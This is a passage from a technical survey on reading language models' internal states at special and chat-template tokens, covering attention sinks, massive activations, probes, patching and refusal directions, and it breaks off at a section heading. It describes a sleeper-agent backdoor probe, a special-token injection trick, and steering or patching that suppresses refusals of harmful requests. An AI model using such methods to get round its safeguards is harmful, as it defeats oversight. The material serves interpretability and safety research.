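# Special and structural tokens as places to read a language model's internal state

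## Special tokens, chat templates and ways to read a model's state

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words, and at every token it computes long lists of numbers that users never see. Interpretability is the field that tries to make sense of those numbers. Its methods could help an overseer tell whether a model has detected a harmful request, which tool it will call next, or whether a hidden trigger in the input has set off unintended behaviour.

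An AI agent's session can run to many thousands of tokens, and the model computes a separate set of numbers for each token at each layer, so it is hard to know where to look. Some tokens, however, serve the same function in session after session, such as marking where a message begins, who is speaking, or where a tool call ends. If a known part of the model's computation reliably collects at such a token, an overseer can decide in advance to read it there. A position like this is called an anchor. The evidence for anchors varies widely in strength, because a token can receive heavy attention from the rest of the text while holding little information, and it can hold information that doesn't affect what the model does.

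### Tokens and the chat template

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives a vocabulary of 151,646 entries. All but three are ordinary pieces of text, such as "token" and "ization", which make up the word "tokenization". The other three are special tokens, which are entries reserved for structure. They mark the end of a document, the start of a conversational turn and the end of a turn. *LLMON* (2026), which proposes a markup language built from special tokens, explains that the tokenizer handles each one as a single unit and never splits it or merges it with its neighbours. Newlines and punctuation often mark structure too, but without a reserved entry. The wider term "structural token" covers them as well as special tokens.

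A chat template is the fixed pattern that turns a conversation into one long sequence of tokens. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* sets out the template for Gemma 4, a family of models with downloadable weights, using a question about the weather. In order, and with the special tokens described in words, the sequence runs like this:

| Order | What stands there | Label | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
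| 1 | Turn-opening token, the word "system", newline | Role marker | Template |
| 2 | Token that turns thinking on | Mode-switch token | Developer's setting |
| 3 | "You are a helpful assistant." | Ordinary text | Developer |
| 4 | Opening token, description of a temperature function, closing token | Tool-definition delimiters around text | Developer |
| 5 | Turn-closing token, newline | End of turn | Template |
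| 6 | Turn-opening token, the word "user", newline | Role marker | Template |
| 7 | "What's the temperature in London?" | Ordinary text | User |
| 8 | Turn-closing token, newline, turn-opening token, the word "model", newline | Template region (end of turn, then role marker) | Template |
| 9 | Channel-opening token, the word "thought", newline | Reasoning delimiter | Model |
| 10 | The reasoning itself | Ordinary text | Model |
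| 11 | Channel-closing token | Reasoning delimiter | Model |
| 12 | Tool-call-opening token | Tool-call delimiter | Model |
| 13 | Function name, then "London" between two quoting tokens | Text with string delimiters | Model |
| 14 | Tool-call-closing token, tool-result-opening token | Tool delimiters | Model, which then halts |
| 15 | 15 degrees, and "sunny" between two quoting tokens | Text with string delimiters | Application |
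| 16 | Tool-result-closing token | Tool delimiter | Application |
| 17 | "The temperature in London is 15 degrees and it is sunny." | Ordinary text | Model |
| 18 | Turn-closing token | End of turn | Model |

The role marker consists of a reserved token followed by an ordinary word and a newline. The model also generates many of the structural tokens itself. For example, the token that opens a tool call marks where the call begins and is also the model's decision to make one.

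Other model families format the same conversation differently. Many start it with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which Qwen lacks. Gemma places a tool's result inside the model's own turn, while Qwen wraps it in tags and presents it as a special kind of user message.

A special token has no meaning to a model until the model is trained to use it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of language models, describes new tokens for assistant turns, thinking and tool calls that kept their random starting values throughout the first and longest phase of training. In the larger model, the mismatch between these values and those of ordinary tokens then destabilised the next phase. The developers fixed this by setting each new token's values to the average of those for the word pieces in its name and giving it 100 training steps to adapt.

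### The hidden state and the causal mask

The number of a token settles very little about what the model computes there. It selects one starting vector from a table, the same vector every time the token occurs. The layers of the network then revise that vector one after another, and the result after any given layer is the hidden state at that position, also known as the residual stream or activation. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the update at each layer as a sum, which in slightly simplified form is

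new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position on its own, and attention moves information between positions. Attention has many heads working in parallel. For each position, a head assigns the positions it can draw on weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of their vectors. A large weight shows where the head is drawing from, but the vector from that position may be close to zero. This is one reason why a heavily attended token (an "attention sink", in the extreme case) is not necessarily informative.

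The models discussed here use a causal mask, so the hidden state of a structural token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, a study of safety training, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) leave out the template tokens before the user's message because those tokens cannot carry information about the message. They study only the template region, the fixed tokens between the end of the message and the start of the reply. A BOS token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same in every conversation.

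In the weather example, the same turn-opening token appears before "user" and before "model", with the same starting vector each time. But only the hidden state at the later token can contain the question about London.

A special token's printed text also doesn't reliably identify it. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays Andrej Karpathy's explanation that the marker opening the assistant's turn in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini is token 32001. If a user types the same characters, a carefully implemented tokenizer turns them into six ordinary tokens, but many implementations insert the real marker instead. An anchor defined by its printed text could therefore be a set of ordinary tokens that looks like the marker, or a real marker that the template didn't put there.

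### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. The researchers took pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, one answered yes and the other no. They subtracted the average hidden state of the "no" prompts from that of the "yes" prompts to get a direction. Projecting new hidden states at the final token onto this direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random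 negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The training prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. One reason for caution is that, according to MacDiarmid and colleagues, the two kinds of input lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. They examined an existing truth probe at the last token of the prompt with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into thousands of separate features. The features that the probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answer. Removing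 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features drove the answer.

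Activation patching tests use more directly, by copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. In an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a teaching tool for these methods, one prompt concerns the city of the Eiffel Tower and the other the city of the Colosseum. Left alone, the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome". The user takes the hidden state at "Tower" after layer 20 and puts it into the Colosseum run at the same layer, and the model now answers "Paris". Leong and colleagues give the general measure:

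effect = (chosen score with the patch) − (same score without it),

where the score could be the probability of "Paris". A large effect shows that the copied state was enough to change the answer in that context. It leaves open how the model normally computes the answer, and it holds for one pair of prompts, one layer and one position, so researchers usually repeat the test across many of each.

Steering also changes the hidden state, but by adding a chosen vector to it while the model runs. To make replies more formal, a researcher could average the hidden states for formal replies, subtract the average for casual ones, and add a multiple of the difference. If the tone shifts as the multiple grows, the direction has a causal influence on tone. Barez and colleagues report that such vectors reliably change style, helpfulness and the tendency to refuse requests. They also warn that a direction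 found on one model or kind of prompt may fail on another. The added vector may disturb several features at once, or produce the wanted behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

### Why structural tokens might gather computation

There are several reasons to expect useful hidden states at structural tokens. A full stop follows a complete sentence and a role marker follows a complete message, so the model can summarize the finished text at those positions. Chat training repeats the same template tokens across many examples, which gives the model many chances to learn a use for them. A newline also has little meaning of its own, so its hidden state may have more room for other information than a noun's. The last token of the template is especially relevant because the model computes the first token of its output directly from the hidden state there.

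Experiments on punctuation support some of this. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested how well earlier text could be reconstructed from the hidden state at a single token. Reconstruction worked best from determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives. Determiners and punctuation ranked highest in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested. Since "the" did as well as a comma, a token's lack of meaning may matter more than its structural role. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes recovered the subject, verb and object of a sentence from the hidden state at its full stop.

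*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) goes beyond what researchers can decode to causal tests, where the results are less consistent. In the later layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the researchers could set almost every hidden state to zero and still get good answers, as long as they kept the states at full stops and question marks. Zeroing only those states made performance collapse. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation alone was enough only in the first and last layers, and in a Gemma model only in layers 12, 15 and 17, with no layer where it was both sufficient and necessary. Models evidently can store what they need at punctuation, but this does not hold consistently across models.

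### Four questions for a proposed anchor

High probe accuracy suggests that the information can be decoded at an anchor token, but a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and training the same probe on random labels as a control. Only the margin over that control counts as evidence about the hidden state. It also makes sense to run the probe on neighbouring tokens, since a result at a role marker is less interesting if any nearby word gives the same result.

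How accurately a probe can read information from a model's state does not always match how much that state influences the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the positions covering the objects affected the count, although probes could barely read it there. By the final layers, probes could easily read the count at those positions, but the positions no longer influenced the output. An overseer who chose a layer by probe accuracy alone would therefore have picked one where intervening on those positions had no effect.

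Large models hold much of what they compute in several places, so the information at an anchor may also be stored elsewhere. Barez and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can survive the removal of information it was using, because another pathway takes over. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to block a behaviour by editing the anchor. For monitoring, extra copies do no harm as long as they agree, but there is a serious problem if the model can reach the same decision by a route that leaves the anchor unchanged.

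A readout may stop working when the prompt, template or weights change. Rewording a request is the mildest test. Templates can change between versions of a model. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, written for earlier versions, specifies a different pair of turn tokens from the ones in Gemma 4. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families use entirely different token sequences for the same role. Retraining is the hardest case. Barez and colleagues report that the directions representing a feature keep drifting after the feature has formed, and that a probe trained on one saved version of a model degrades on another. Even if the template stays the same and the overseer still knows which token to read, the old probe may no longer read it correctly.

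## The first token and the attention sink

The first token is the easiest anchor to find, because it is in the same place in every input. It also receives more attention than any other. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model goes to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of attention heads. The survey defines an attention sink as a token that receives a great deal of attention but contributes little meaning. BOS is therefore a good test of whether attention shows where information is. In models with a causal mask it doesn't, because of how attention works.

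### Why the weight has to go somewhere

Each position supplies three vectors to an attention head: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the current position with the key of every position it can draw on, and each comparison gives a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

weight of position j = e^(score of j) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all available positions).

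The head uses these weights to average the value vectors. Because the weights must add up to 1, the head still has to give weight to some token even when none is relevant.

Suppose a head gives a sink token a score of 6 and four ordinary tokens scores of 0. Since e^6 is about 403 and e^0 is 1, the sink receives 403/407, or about 99%, of the attention, and each ordinary token receives about 0.25%. If the ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.1, the head's output has a length of at most about 0.11 and barely changes the hidden state. Without the sink, each ordinary token would receive 25% of the attention, and the head would add the average of four irrelevant vectors to the hidden state.

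The same head can still produce an output close to full size when an ordinary token scores high enough. If one scores 10 instead of 0, it takes about 98% of the weight and the sink drops to 2%. Barbero and colleagues describe a real head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. In their example, the value vector is shortest at BOS and longest at the apostrophe.

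An early systematic study supports the idea that the sum-to-1 rule is at least part of the cause. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models with sigmoid attention, which weights each position separately and lets the total be anything. No sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. (Designers now also remove sinks on purpose, with gates or added tokens.)

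Gu and colleagues also showed that the attention sink depends little on the meaning of the text. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads qualified on natural text and 91% on random tokens. No heads qualified when the input was a single token repeated. In this model, identical tokens at the start of a sequence have identical hidden states, so they all share the features that make the first token a sink, and the attention spreads across them.

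### Massive activations

Those features are easy to see in the hidden state, where a few coordinates are very large and nearly the same for every input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition that counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size in that layer.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values through the network and found that they rise, plateau and then fall. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP in the second layer writes the huge values. They persist because each later layer only adds to the hidden state, and its additions are typically hundreds of times smaller. The MLP in layer 31 then writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancel them.

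The plateau strongly affects what later layers receive, because each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size before using it. If a state has 4,096 numbers, two equal to 1,000 and the rest around 1, rescaling divides everything by about 22. The two large numbers become 45 and the others about 0.05, so anything the others encode nearly vanishes. The result is close to a constant vector, which Sun and colleagues describe as working like an extra set of model parameters.

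Gu and colleagues explain how this constant vector attracts attention in Llama 3 8B. A score is proportional to

length of query × length of key × cosine of the angle between them.

The first token receives a high attention score from almost every position because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens. The key is shorter than other keys, which lowers the score, but the large cosine more than makes up for this. The token's value vector is also short, so it contributes little to the output despite the high scores, much as in the worked example.

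Which coordinates become massive depends partly on the random seed used in training. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m, a small open model, that differed only in their seed. No two versions shared any of their top three coordinates. Within a single training run, the top coordinates settled early and stayed the same across ten unrelated texts. An overseer who wants to filter out these coordinates therefore has to find them again in each newly trained model.

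### How the model finds position zero

Studies published in 2026 have found candidate triggers for the large values by intervening on the models. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, argue that the causal mask is one. The first position attends only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Every later position averages the value vectors of several tokens, which shortens the result when those vectors point in different directions.

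They make this precise with a simplified model in which all value vectors have length 1 and the average similarity between any two is a². The expected squared length of the head's output is then

a² + (1 − a²) × (sum of the squared weights).

At the first position the only weight is 1, so the result is 1. If a² is 0.5 and a later position spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens, the squared weights sum to 0.1 and the result is 0.55. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern. With BOS removed, the attention output in its first layer has an average length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. MLPs in the first two layers amplify this difference into a large vector with a fixed direction. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier ones was enough to turn it into a sink.

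This explains why Llama models have a sink even without a BOS token. Removing BOS from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the share of sink heads from 94% to 89%, and nearly all the loss was in the first two layers. In Mistral 7B, removing it lowered the share from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding window, which limits how far back each token can attend. In long training texts the first token soon drops out of range, so they think Mistral learned to rely on the BOS token itself and never learned to detect the first position.

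Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to one coordinate in the input to an early MLP. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is number 894 of 2,048. It averages 8.8 at the first token, and in one example it ranged from −0.8 to 1.0 at the other tokens. The researchers overwrote this number at the first token and measured attention in the next layer, where the first token normally received 89% of the attention. When they set the number to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share fell to about 46%, with little variation across ten sentences. Part of that 46% is automatic, because the first token's attention to itself is always 100% and counts towards the average.

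Setting the coordinate low enough can switch the sink off, but the sink stayed at full strength at every setting above −2.5, including zero, which is typical of ordinary tokens. The sink therefore doesn't need the high value the coordinate normally has at the first token, and other features of that token must be able to sustain it. Mao and colleagues found a corresponding coordinate in all six models they examined but ran the attention experiment in only one.

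### Do massive activations cause the sink?

In some models they do. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three largest coordinates at zero or at their typical value throughout three models:

| Model | Attention to BOS before | Attention to BOS after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-2 | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| Pythia-410m | 64.0% | 71.3% |

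In Llama the sink almost disappeared, while attention to the previous token hardly changed. The sink remained in GPT-2 and Pythia. The intervention badly damaged the predictions of all three models, so the coordinates matter in GPT-2 and Pythia too, but evidently for something other than maintaining the sink. The test used only eight sequences. In GPT-2 the massive activations appear two layers before the sink, yet removing them left the sink intact, which shows why timing is weak evidence of cause.

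*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces that model's sink largely to how it marks the first position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, which Llama does not. When the researchers replaced the first position's vector with the second's, attention to the first token fell from 56% to 2%. Zeroing the first token's own embedding, which carries its identity, left attention at 56%. GPT-2 also adds a constant term to every query, and removing it cut attention to the first token to 25%. Many other architectures have sinks without that term, so GPT-2's mechanism cannot be the only one.

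They also found that zeroing the weights through which GPT-2's keys read the three massive coordinates lowered attention to the first token to 37%, whereas Li removed the coordinates' values and saw no drop. The two experiments intervene at different points, so both results can be right, but how much GPT-2's sink depends on those coordinates is still unsettled.

In training experiments, Sun and colleagues found that changing how a model normalises its hidden states can suppress massive activations while leaving attention sinks in place. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. A very large hidden state is therefore a useful sign that a position may be a sink, but a position can also be a sink without one.

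### Over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that training reliably produces sinks because they keep the model from mixing its tokens too much. Attention replaces separate vectors with averages, and after many layers of averaging the vectors can become hard to tell apart. A head that puts its attention on the sink does no mixing, so the tokens stay distinct.

They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread to the hidden states of other tokens. It spread much further when they removed BOS. If the account is right, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the share of heads that give BOS more than 80% of their attention rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In small models that the researchers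 trained, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and common when they were much longer.

They then tested whether BOS itself is special by training 120-million-parameter models with and without it. In some runs, tokens could attend across document boundaries, and in others only within their own document.

| Attention in training | BOS in training | Test input | Sink heads | Prediction loss |
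|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across documents | None | Text only | 65% | 2.70 |
| Across documents | Always first | BOS, then text | 91% | 2.69 |
| Across documents | Always first | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Within documents | None | Text only | 28% | 2.67 |
| Within documents | Before each document | BOS, then text | 83% | 2.67 |
| Within documents | Before each document | Text only | 50% | 2.68 |

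A model trained without BOS forms a sink at whatever token comes first, and predicts text as well as a model trained with BOS. But a model trained with BOS always in first place comes to depend on it. Without BOS, the sink disappears and the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, nearly triples.

That collapse fits the over-mixing account but doesn't prove it, because a model that has never processed text without BOS might fail for other reasons. Mistral is a partial counterexample. When Peng and colleagues removed its BOS token, the sink collapsed, but the loss on short texts fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Barbero and colleagues call sinks necessary for learning from long contexts. The sigmoid experiments and the results of Sun and colleagues suggest instead that a sink is one convenient way to limit mixing, and that a model with other means can do without it.

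### No operation or broadcast

The worked example and the over-mixing account both treat the sink as a way for a head to do nothing, often called a no-operation. In the rival broadcast account, the sink's value vector has a normal length, and the head adds it to every token that attends to the sink. The attention weights look the same in both cases, so *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measurements to distinguish them. The first compares the length of the sink's value vector with the lengths of other tokens' value vectors. The second checks whether the head's updates to different tokens are all multiples of a single vector, as they should be if every token receives the same broadcast.

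DINOv2-G, a model that processes images, had both kinds of sink by these measurements. Many sinks in the earlier layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while others in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and nearly identical updates.

Interventions in pretrained image models confirmed the difference. Zeroing the value vector of a no-operation sink changed little, but giving it an ordinary token's value disrupted the model's later representations. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value was disruptive. Replacing that value with the sink value from a different image did much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary token's value, so even what a broadcast sink sends seems to be largely the same from image to image.

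These are image models, in which every position can attend to every other, so the proportions may not carry over to language models. The short value vectors that Gu and colleagues and Barbero and colleagues measured favour the no-operation account for the first token in Llama 3 8B and for the apostrophe head in Gemma. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle sound and video as well as text, gives some support to the broadcast account. It describes the sink's contribution as a bias that the model adds to all tokens. A small value vector can still matter if many heads add it at many positions, so both accounts may hold to different degrees.

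For an overseer, the accounts differ less than they seem to. If the sink is a no-operation, it holds little content to read. If it is a broadcast, its content might be worth reading, but only if it varies with the prompt, and in a causal model the content at the first token cannot depend on the text that follows.

### The first token cannot describe the prompt

Because BOS can attend only to itself, every head in the first layer gives it a weight of 1 and returns BOS's value vector. The MLP brings in nothing from other positions, so the layer's output at BOS depends only on the BOS token and the model's weights. The same is true of every later layer. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) state in *BOS Summary* that, under standard causal masking, the BOS representation "carries no information about the input".

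The BOS state is identical for every prompt, so a probe at this position gives every prompt the same score, for an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever it was trained to detect. Activation patching fails for the same reason, since copying the BOS state from a harmful prompt into a harmless one changes nothing. Neither result is evidence about whether the model has recognised the harm.

BOS can still have a large causal effect. In Barbero and colleagues' small model, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, even though its hidden state held no information about the text. Editing the state at BOS can also affect every later token that attends to it. Researchers might therefore be able to steer a model from this position, but they can't use its state to learn how the model interpreted a prompt.

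Later tokens do vary in how much they attend to BOS. Li examined induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding where it occurred before. On ordinary text, these heads attend mainly to BOS. When a string of random tokens appears twice, they put 84% to 93% of their attention during the second copy on the matching position in the first. The drop in attention to BOS shows that the head has found a match, but it depends on the later tokens' queries, so an overseer would have to look at those.

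In a model without a BOS token, the first token's hidden state is still the same in every conversation if the chat template always opens with the same token, as Qwen's does with its turn-opening marker. If every conversation also opens with the same system prompt, the hidden states throughout that prompt are the same each time. If the first token is an ordinary word, its state can reflect that word but nothing that follows.

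Zhu and colleagues show that the causal mask keeps BOS from taking in the prompt. While the model reads the prompt, they let BOS attend to all of it at a single layer, leaving every other token's attention unchanged. BOS then gathers information from the whole prompt and passes it on to later tokens. Without retraining, average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose from 77.3% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 78.6% in Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 72.7% to 73.9% in Gemma 3 12B. BOS also became less dominant as a sink. An overseer could in principle read the modified BOS token, but the modification changes the computation being inspected, and better benchmark scores do not show that a probe could recover a particular judgement from that token.

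### Sinks later in the text

The argument does not cover sinks that form later in the text, often on punctuation or other tokens with little meaning. These tokens can attend to the text before them, and full stops, as noted earlier, hold information about the sentence they close.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that later sinks "catch, tag, and release" other tokens. They illustrate this with a two-layer model that receives a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in the middle and has to average only the numbers after it. In the first layer, each number after the separator attends almost entirely to the separator, which makes the separator a sink. The separator's value vector is zero in the coordinate that holds the numbers and very large in a second coordinate, the tag. Each number that attends to the separator keeps its own value and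 gains this tag, an extreme value like those in real models. In the second layer, the last token attends evenly to the tagged numbers and ignores the rest, which gives the right average.

In Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, the researchers found an early head with two sinks. Tokens that attended to the same sink ended up with similar vectors, and this grouping was still visible in layer 17. The tags therefore survive, but this doesn't show that the model uses them. To test whether it does, the researchers compressed the model with several methods that each removed half of its weights. Methods that destroyed some of the sinks also left the model less able to benefit from worked examples in its prompt. This suggests that the model uses the tags, but such compression also damages much else in the model.

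Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier accounts are right about the first token and that their own explains the later sinks. Peng and colleagues are more critical of the later sinks, citing work in which suppressing them improved performance. Even if tagging happens, a later sink is not necessarily a good anchor. A tag can mark which part of the text a token belongs to without recording what that part is about. The useful information may be spread over the tagged tokens, and an overseer cannot know the sink's position in advance because it depends on the text.

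### Models without a causal mask

The argument fails altogether when the first token can attend to later tokens. It can do so in most image models and in older language models such as BERT, where the structural tokens that attract attention can also draw on the whole input. Diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps, also usually let tokens attend in both directions.

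In diffusion language models, the sink may move. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found sinks that changed position from one step to the next, though those in one of the models it studied, MMaDA-8B, were mostly fixed. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the moving sinks often fall on mask tokens and white space, and replacing them with a dedicated token in a fixed position improved performance. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that blocking the main sinks does little harm to these models, whereas removing sinks can severely harm a model with a causal mask. The first token of a diffusion model could therefore describe the prompt, but it isn't safe to assume that it does or that the model depends on it.

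### How sinks mislead

A token's effect on a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. A plot of attention weights shows only the weight, so the bright vertical stripe of a sink is easy to mistake for a sign that the token is important. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on BOS, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 20% on a person's name, whose value vector has length 2. BOS contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the output and the name contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, five times as much, even though the name gets a quarter of the weight that BOS does.

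Deleting the BOS column and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 creates a different error. In the first worked example, this would raise the weight of each of the four ordinary tokens from about 0.25% to 25%, and a head that was doing almost nothing would appear to be attending strongly to all four. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector avoids both errors, although it doesn't show whether later layers use the result.

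Massive activations can also distort methods that don't use attention. Suppose a researcher averages the hidden states over each prompt before training a probe, and one coordinate at BOS equals 1,000. BOS alone then adds 100 to that coordinate's average for a ten-token prompt but 20 for a fifty-token prompt. If the harmful prompts in the training set are longer than the harmless ones, the probe can separate the two groups by length and appear to detect harm. Leaving the first token out of the average removes this shortcut. Verbalizers, which are language models trained to describe hidden states in words, also tend to give poor results at positions with massive activations.

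## The template tokens just before the reply

The template tokens can attend to the whole request, unlike the BOS token. In Llama 3 there are five: the end-of-turn token, a token that opens the header, the word "assistant", a token that closes the header, and a blank line. The model computes the first token of its reply from the hidden state at the blank line.

The template tokens just before the reply must carry some information about it. A refusal usually differs from a compliant reply from the first word, such as "Sorry" instead of "Sure", so by the last layer the state at the last position must encode that difference. A probe that detects it may have found little more than the next word. These tokens are a more useful place to read the model's state if the information appears in the middle layers or at earlier template tokens, if it covers more than the first word, and if the model relies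 on it. Most of the research concerns refusal, because both outcomes are easy to produce and tell apart.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched the template region of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, for a direction that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At every layer and template position, they subtracted the model's average internal state on the harmless instructions from its average on the harmful ones. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template positions, so it yields 160 candidate directions. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to pick the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

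Adding the chosen direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the health benefits of yoga and replied that yoga could be dangerous. Intervening on the direction could also suppress refusals of harmful requests.

The direction therefore affects behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model makes its decision in the template, because the researchers took the direction from one template position and then intervened at every position in the text. They also describe their work as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

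Later studies differ on where to read refusal and on how many directions it has. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads it at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B, but in Llama 3.1 8B at the fifth token from the end, which is the end-of-turn token in Llama 3's template. An overseer would have to find the best position for each model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along 11 refusal directions and found that the direction affected which kind of refusal was most common. In one kind, for example, the model says it is unable to act. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds separate directions for refusals that come from a lack of knowledge and those that come from safety training. A high reading on a single averaged direction can therefore indicate that a refusal is coming without showing why.

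### How the request reaches the last token

Leong and colleagues tested the role of the template region in six safety-trained models: two sizes of Gemma 2, two Llama 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. For each model, they paired every harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, so that length could not explain any difference.

For each attention head, they first measured how much weight the last template token gave to the request and to the template region, then compared harmful with harmless requests. Attention tended to shift from the request to the template when the request was harmful. In Llama 3 8B, the request lost 5 percentage points on average and the template gained 4.5. One head in layer 17 attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

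Llama 2 7B shows why this is weak evidence on its own. Its attention to the request fell by 17.8 points, but its attention to the template rose by only 2.5. Another 15 points went to the first token, which Leong and colleagues suggest these heads were using as an attention sink.

For the causal test, the researchers needed a quick way to score whether the model was about to comply. They built a probe from the average difference between the last-layer states for harmless and harmful requests at the last template token. It classified requests with 98.7% accuracy on average across the models. High accuracy is unsurprising this close to the output, but it makes the probe a convenient proxy for the model's decision.

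They then ran each harmful request and replaced some value vectors with those from its harmless partner, either in the request alone or in the template region alone. They left out the last token because the probe reads it directly. They expressed each effect as a share of the gap between the harmful and harmless scores. For example, if the harmful request scores −4 and the harmless one 6, a patch that raises the score to 4 closes 80% of the gap.

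Patching a few important heads in the template region closed much of the gap, while patching the same heads in the request did little. In most models, patching in the request remained much less effective however many heads the researchers patched.

The result shows that information about the harm reaches the last token mostly through the template tokens before it, and much less directly from the request. This doesn't mean that the content of the request is unimportant. When the researchers patched the request, the template tokens already contained information from the harmful version, which was still available to the last token.

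Leong and colleagues also patched whole hidden states from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and position at a time. The strongest effects came from template tokens before the last one, mostly in the middle layers. The model therefore has and uses the information well before the state that produces the first word of the reply. In a small case study on Gemma 2 2B, two prompts ended in the same quotation mark, and patching at that mark had a similar effect. This fits the evidence that models store information at punctuation, and it means the useful region can begin before the template.

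Changing only the template region also affected full replies, making the models comply with many harmful requests. One of these replies opened with "A simple math problem!", although the request had nothing to do with math. The phrase probably came from the harmless request that supplied the patched values, so the region seems to pass on a request's topic as well as its harmfulness.

### Evidence from newer models

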